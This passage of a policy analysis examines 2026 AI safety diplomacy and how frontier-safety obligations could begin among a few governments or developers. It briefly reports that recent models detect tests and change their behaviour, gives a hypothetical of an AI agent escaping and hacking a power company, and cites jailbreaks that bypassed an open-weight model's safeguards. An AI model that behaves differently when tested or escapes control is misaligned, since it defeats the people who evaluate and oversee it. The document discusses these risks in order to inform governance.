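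| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | No | Asks for mandatory testing and a possible international institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states at first | No | No | Publish test results in a standard format; developers to build shutdown mechanisms |

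The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promises about dangerous models got weaker. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the French and Indian hosts chose broader themes than Britain had. These changes probably mattered more than the trade-off between breadth and depth that Downs and colleagues described, though the pattern resembles it. Signing also required so little of governments that a signature is weak evidence of their intentions.

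### The call at the United Nations

By September 2026 some governments wanted firmer language. Finland and Norway led a statement published on September 21, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as its first signatories. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

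The call for frontier AI control gained signatories quickly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries on September 22, and the Turkish article *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) reported 26 three days later, still without the United States or China. France had not signed at launch, according to *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique). The signatories mostly asked others to act, which helps explain why so many could sign within a week.

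### The Paris Call

On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Six states signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

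*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI is also missing from the list of signatories. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

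All of the first six states except France had signed the September call when it launched. The call's other 15 launch signatories, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, did not sign in Paris. They may have been unwilling to sign a text that committed them to more, or they may not have been part of Macron's meeting.

Macron named three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluation, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and set up a public repository for them. Outsiders will be able to see whether signatories do this, although the text sets no date.

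Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also committed to mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company can comply without changing its practices.

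Developers only acknowledged the risk of open-weight models, whose users can strip out the safeguards, and the importance of addressing it. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds no obligation in countries whose authorities have done neither.

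CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the declaration weak, and the text contains no shared risk limits. Suppose two signatories run the same test and find that their models can each help a novice with four of the ten steps in making a pathogen. Both could publish these results in the standard format, and one could cancel its release while the other went ahead. Governments had promised in Seoul to work on such limits, but two and a half years later a smaller and more willing group still had none.

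One defence of the Paris Call is that countries may have to agree on how to measure something before they can agree on a limit. The United States and Britain agreed on how to measure bank capital before the Group of Ten set a minimum. But the bank supervisors were already working towards a number, and the Paris signatories have not promised to set one.

### The safety institutes

Government testing bodies are a different kind of pioneer group because they have staff and do technical work. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. An international network of such bodies was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them and launched its own counterpart in February 2025.

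The member institutes share testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, they tried out common tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could change the results. The Basel Committee had a similar problem when 32 banks assessed the same loans, but the institutes found theirs before anyone had based a rule on the tests.

Members of the network can keep some of its benefits from outsiders. An institute that learns to test AI models for hacking ability can teach its partners first and outsiders later or never. Access to unreleased models is even more valuable, but companies grant it mostly to the American and British institutes, which cannot simply pass it on to other members. This may be why the network still had the same ten members in December 2025, when it changed its name.

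The network's new name, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety". Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US body had become CAISI. The narrower purpose probably helped keep the Trump administration in the group, since countries can share a test without committing to act on the result. It also leaves the network with no authority over what a government should do when a model fails. The Paris Call's signatories want the network to make results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in other regions, which would expand its work but not its authority.

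### A treaty without ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among those that signed on the first day. A year later, more than a dozen governments had signed, but none had ratified it, so the treaty did not yet bind anyone.

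The treaty needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. That bar is much lower than the Montreal Protocol's, so the AI treaty could start without any country that hosts a leading developer. Its content also limits what it could do for frontier safety. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. It exempts national security and largely excludes research on systems not yet made available for use.

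### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
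2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This offer gives governments without their own testers a practical reason to take part, much as help with new technology did for poorer members of the Montreal Protocol.

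Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham hopes to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind tougher financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown had the advantage that most of the governments involved had just paid for bank rescues, and that the Basel Committee already existed to turn their agreement into numerical standards. The AI Security Institute could do some of that technical work, but it belongs to one country.

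Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'*, an article on Burnham's September speech to the United Nations, that Trump rejects global AI rules. The speech also brought a British-American partnership on AI and defence. The G20 normally works by consensus, so American objections could reduce the compact to something like the New Delhi declaration. The other members have recently gone ahead without the United States, adopting a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 while it boycotted the summit. A compact adopted in the same way would probably be stronger, but it would not cover the country with the most advanced developers.

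Britain has prioritised this international agreement over a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament want stronger domestic oversight. The case for waiting is weak here. Hoel's theory offers some support for it, because a country that has already acted has less to trade in a negotiation, but other governments are unlikely to sign the compact in return for a British law on British developers. The United States and Britain also got their bank capital deal in 1987 partly by acting before everyone else had agreed. A domestic law would give Britain a tested text to propose and powers to demand information from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If Britain waits and the G20 talks fail, it will have spent a year without the text or the powers.

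### The United States and China

Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled a briefing paper for a July 2026 meeting *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The two governments then began to talk more. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither side published terms. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In 2024, Joe Biden and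 Xi had made a narrower statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps and requires the least sacrifice. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese power company. Beijing could mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington would help both sides avoid a dangerous response. Both governments can benefit without slowing AI development or trusting each other's promises, so there is nothing to free-ride on. Guardrails on development are harder because each government would have to give something up and would need to know whether the other was complying. Nobody can check compliance with guardrails that have no published terms.

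### Does only a deal between the two matter?

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If the two governments bound their own companies, they would cover nearly all frontier development without persuading 20 others. If they did not, the other signatories could not compensate for their absence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) largely agrees, arguing that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both governments. Similarly, in Gan's two-country model, only an agreement could extend a pause beyond the time the follower needs to catch up.

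The case for a smaller group depends more on what its members can offer or withhold than on their size. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers, countries with influence but no claim to dominate, increasingly see a need to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not, so a small group of states can obtain promises from companies beyond its borders. But the first six states to sign account for only about 7 percent of the world economy, and the Paris Call does not make access to their markets conditional on compliance. The EU can already impose that condition under its AI Act. If it adopted the Paris signatories' test methods as a way to show compliance with the Act, companies that never signed, including Google and Meta, would have a reason to use them.

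The record since 2023 gives neither argument much support. The United States and China have signed only declarations that asked little of them, and the United States left in 2025 when its own politics changed, regardless of what earlier signatories did. The two countries also have no bilateral agreement with public terms. The smaller groups have at least written down commitments that someone can check, such as publishing test results in a standard format. The Montreal Protocol also started with a limited group, but that group included every major producer. The comparison would hold for the governments behind the Paris Call only if the United States joined, which would be easier for a later administration if American companies already followed a written standard.

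## Which AI safety obligations can start with a few, and which need everyone?

Some safety obligations are much easier for a small group to manage than others. The Paris signatories, for example, agreed on a format for test results but not on a limit for dangerous models. The difference depends on who benefits, whether members can exclude outsiders from the benefit, how much business a company loses to rivals by complying, and whether others can see that it complies.

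### Six obligations compared

**Publishing a safety framework** is a small burden for a developer. Rivals can read and copy the text, so the publisher can't keep the benefit to itself. Outsiders can see immediately whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it follows it. One company can start alone, as Anthropic did in 2023. But several signers of the Seoul commitments published nothing, so even an obligation this light needs a law to reach companies that won't act to avoid embarrassment.

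**Reporting incidents** helps other developers most, because they can check their own systems for the same fault. A small group of companies can start by exchanging confidential reports, since they can exclude outsiders and each new member adds information to share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had such an arrangement since 2025, though Felstead found very few public details about how it works. Public reporting needs a legal deadline and a penalty, because companies can hide incidents and one that reports honestly looks worse than a rival that stays silent.

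**Securing model weights** mainly protects the developer's own investment, so each company has a reason to do it without an agreement. But that self-interest falls well short of justifying the security needed to stop a determined state, which no company can reach alone. Only an auditor can check the measures, since publishing them in detail would help thieves. Securing the weights also doesn't stop rivals from training on a model's answers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to train on the answers of American models.

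**Outside evaluation** takes staff time, exposes secrets and may delay a release. The public gains most from it, but a developer can win business with an evaluator's report if large customers ask for one. If evaluators publish, others can see that the developer is keeping the obligation. The test results may still be unreliable. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

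**Safeguards on released models**, such as filters that refuse to help with a cyberattack, protect the attacker's likely victims whether or not they bought the product, and members can't withhold that protection from anyone. The safeguards annoy some legitimate users, who can move to a more permissive rival. This obligation is the easiest to check because anyone with an account can try to bypass the filters.

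**Limiting the pace of capability gains** is the most costly commitment for early adopters, because rivals share the added safety and take their customers. In Gan's model, when one of three developers slowed down alone, it achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Outsiders can't see a company's internal models, so they may not notice a breach for months.

| Obligation | Can members keep the gain? | Cost against rivals | Can others see it kept? | How it can start |
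|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No | Low | Publication, but not practice | One company, then a law for the rest |
| Report incidents | Yes, if reports are confidential | Low to medium | Hardly | A small group privately; a law for public reports |
| Secure weights | Mostly | Low at first, very high against states | Only by auditors | One company, with government help at the top level |
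| Outside evaluation | Partly, if customers ask for reports | Medium | Yes, if evaluators publish | A small group with a participation clause |
| Safeguards on released models | No | Medium | Yes, by testing the product | One company, then a rule that covers open-weight models |
| Limit the pace | No | High | Only by insiders | A conditional commitment by all the leading developers, or a binding rule |

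### What open-weight models undermine

Leakage is a risk for any group that restrains itself, and open-weight models make it worse because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee spent seven months examining why American firms use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model competed at the price.

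Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, because the weights are free to download and both can run them on their own or other companies' servers.

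These companies chose the models for price and quality, so the findings don't show that safety rules drove them away from American products. But they show how easily customers could leave if safety work made American models slower or more expensive. Switching again is harder, and DoorDash expects to need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

Attackers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, the first model with that ability. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against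 safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

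Anthropic's restraint therefore gave trusted defenders time. During those five months, they used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The gain is real but temporary, and it depends on how quickly owners repair their systems.

Leakage does the most damage to safeguards on released models and to limits on pace. If an attacker can download a capable model without working filters, the filters on everyone else's models protect fewer people. If a group slows down, developers outside it can catch up and publish the result. Leakage only partly weakens weight security. Guarding a model that is no better than a free one achieves little, but the most advanced models are still worth stealing.

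The other three obligations are still useful whatever other companies release. Outsiders can learn about a company from its own framework or incident reports. Outside evaluation is even easier for open-weight models, since Irregular and CAISI could test GLM-5.3 without waiting for Z.ai to sign anything.

### Levers on those who stay out

A lever attracts laggards only if complying removes the penalty. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol, for example, could keep trading by meeting its limits.

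Government purchasing fails that test in its current form. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the House committees recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The proposed ban depends on where a model comes from, so Z.ai would gain nothing by adding better safeguards. A rule that agencies buy only models with an independent evaluator's report would give every developer a reason to comply. The main objection to either rule is cost. Chinese industry experts raise it in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by Global Times, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but DoorDash's six months suggest that they have a point.

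The EU's AI Act already makes market access conditional on conduct and lets the Commission order a model withdrawn. Such an order works well against a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but badly against open weights, because users keep the copies they have downloaded.

Controlling the supply of chips has the widest reach, and democracies could use it to build a coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that member countries share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country prepared to meet the coalition's standards. His company would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese rivals. The limits may also not constrain China enough. A congressional advisory body found that China's open models let it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power, according to The News' *China's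 open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

Cloud companies could set a similar condition for American developers by renting large amounts of computing power only to those with an evaluator's report. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, so they would be policing their competitors. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have taken a step toward such a condition.

Liability is already in use in the class action over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Its weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns, which economists call the "judgment-proof" problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful.

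Insurance could fill part of the gap, as it did for nuclear operators. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns to cover only itself. The mutual could inspect its members and charge careless ones higher premiums. The main objection is that nobody has the loss records to price an AI catastrophe. If an insurer set premiums too low, developers would have less financial reason to be careful.

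### The antitrust obstacle

Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to reduce sales much like price-fixing. They condemn the most blatant restraints outright and judge others under a "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. It is doubtful that safety counts as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work, and an expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may rule out trading competition for safety.

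Within a week of Amodei's September essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreed slowdown would reduce what they got for their money. Much of their case rests on the other companies' leaders publicly supporting the essay the day it appeared, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). These public replies are weak evidence of a deal. The plaintiffs accept that one company may slow down alone and that companies may ask the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to the alleged private agreement among the companies to slow down.

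Some AI companies wanted Congress or regulators to grant them a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Critics outside the government agree, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

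Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted also opposed an exemption, and one recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many of the experts wanted guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Felstead would go further and create safe harbours modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research.

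Antitrust guidance should be enough for joint testing and exchanging incident reports, provided that companies leave out prices, customers and release plans. A limit on pace is different because its purpose is to hold back the product. A review letter would not protect companies from private lawsuits like the one subscribers brought. A law that sets the pace for everyone would remove the problem, since the companies would no longer be agreeing among themselves.

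### A worked case: four developers and outside evaluation

Suppose four American developers consider having an outside evaluator test each leading model before release. Testing costs a company $5 million per model, and the delay shifts $10 million of business from each developer that tests to each one that doesn't. Large customers give an extra $20 million of business to any developer with an evaluator's report. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, leaving out the benefit to public safety.

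| Members | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | 10 |
| 2 | −5 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | – |

A company that commits alone loses 15, so the agreement needs a minimum participation clause, which should require three members. Three members each gain 5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the company that left would get nothing. The fourth company could ignore a clause that required all four, because the other three would still do better by going ahead without it. It would then collect 30 instead of 15.

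The clause starts the group, but the fourth company will join only if customers' extra business is worth more than 35. At 40, the fourth company earns 35 as a member and 30 outside. Even a company that joined alone would then gain 5, so the companies would no longer need the clause. Federal purchasing rules or an insurer's requirement could raise the value of the extra business above 35.

The clause should also name the developers that count towards the three. Otherwise, companies that seldom train frontier models could bring it into force. Such companies were among the signers of the White House commitments in 2023.

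The agreement would set dates for results in advance, which the White House accord still does not do. Evaluators would get access to members' models within three months of the third signature. Leading models released more than six months after that signature would have completed a short set of tests, and those released after a year the full set. The companies would include the full set in the original text so that customers could judge them by it before it took effect, as investors judged banks by Basel III.

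Each year an independent standards body would automatically add any test that at least two members already ran, so one laggard could not block an improvement. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's own policy, that requirements of little value can end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort. To limit this problem as the list grows, the standards body could replace a test with one that reveals more, but members could not simply drop it.

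An exit rule would let a member leave after giving six months' notice and publishing its reasons, but the member would still have to evaluate any model whose training began before it gave notice. That would stop a company from leaving just to release its next model first. If a rival outside the group released an untested model of similar ability, members could run only the most urgent tests, but they could not skip testing altogether. The evaluator, not the company, would decide whether a rival's release met this condition.

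Exempting companies by revenue, as California does, would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. The group could instead pay for a quick screening of small developers' models and require the full evaluation only of those that reach a set level of ability. If 20 developers each needed a $100,000 screening, this would cost $2 million a year, or $500,000 for each of four members. Evaluators could screen open-weight models from China in the same way and publish the results alongside the members' own.

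To limit the antitrust risk, each developer would sign its own contract with the evaluator and keep its release dates from the others. The contracts would require finished tests but set no common waiting period. The developers would also ask for a business review letter before they began.

They should not give the group a joint veto over releases, which would look too much like rivals agreeing to withhold a product. If a model failed, its developer would decide what to do, and the evaluator would publish the result on the day of release. A developer could still release a dangerous model. Amodei's June proposal would instead let the government block a model after an independent assessment found unacceptable risks.
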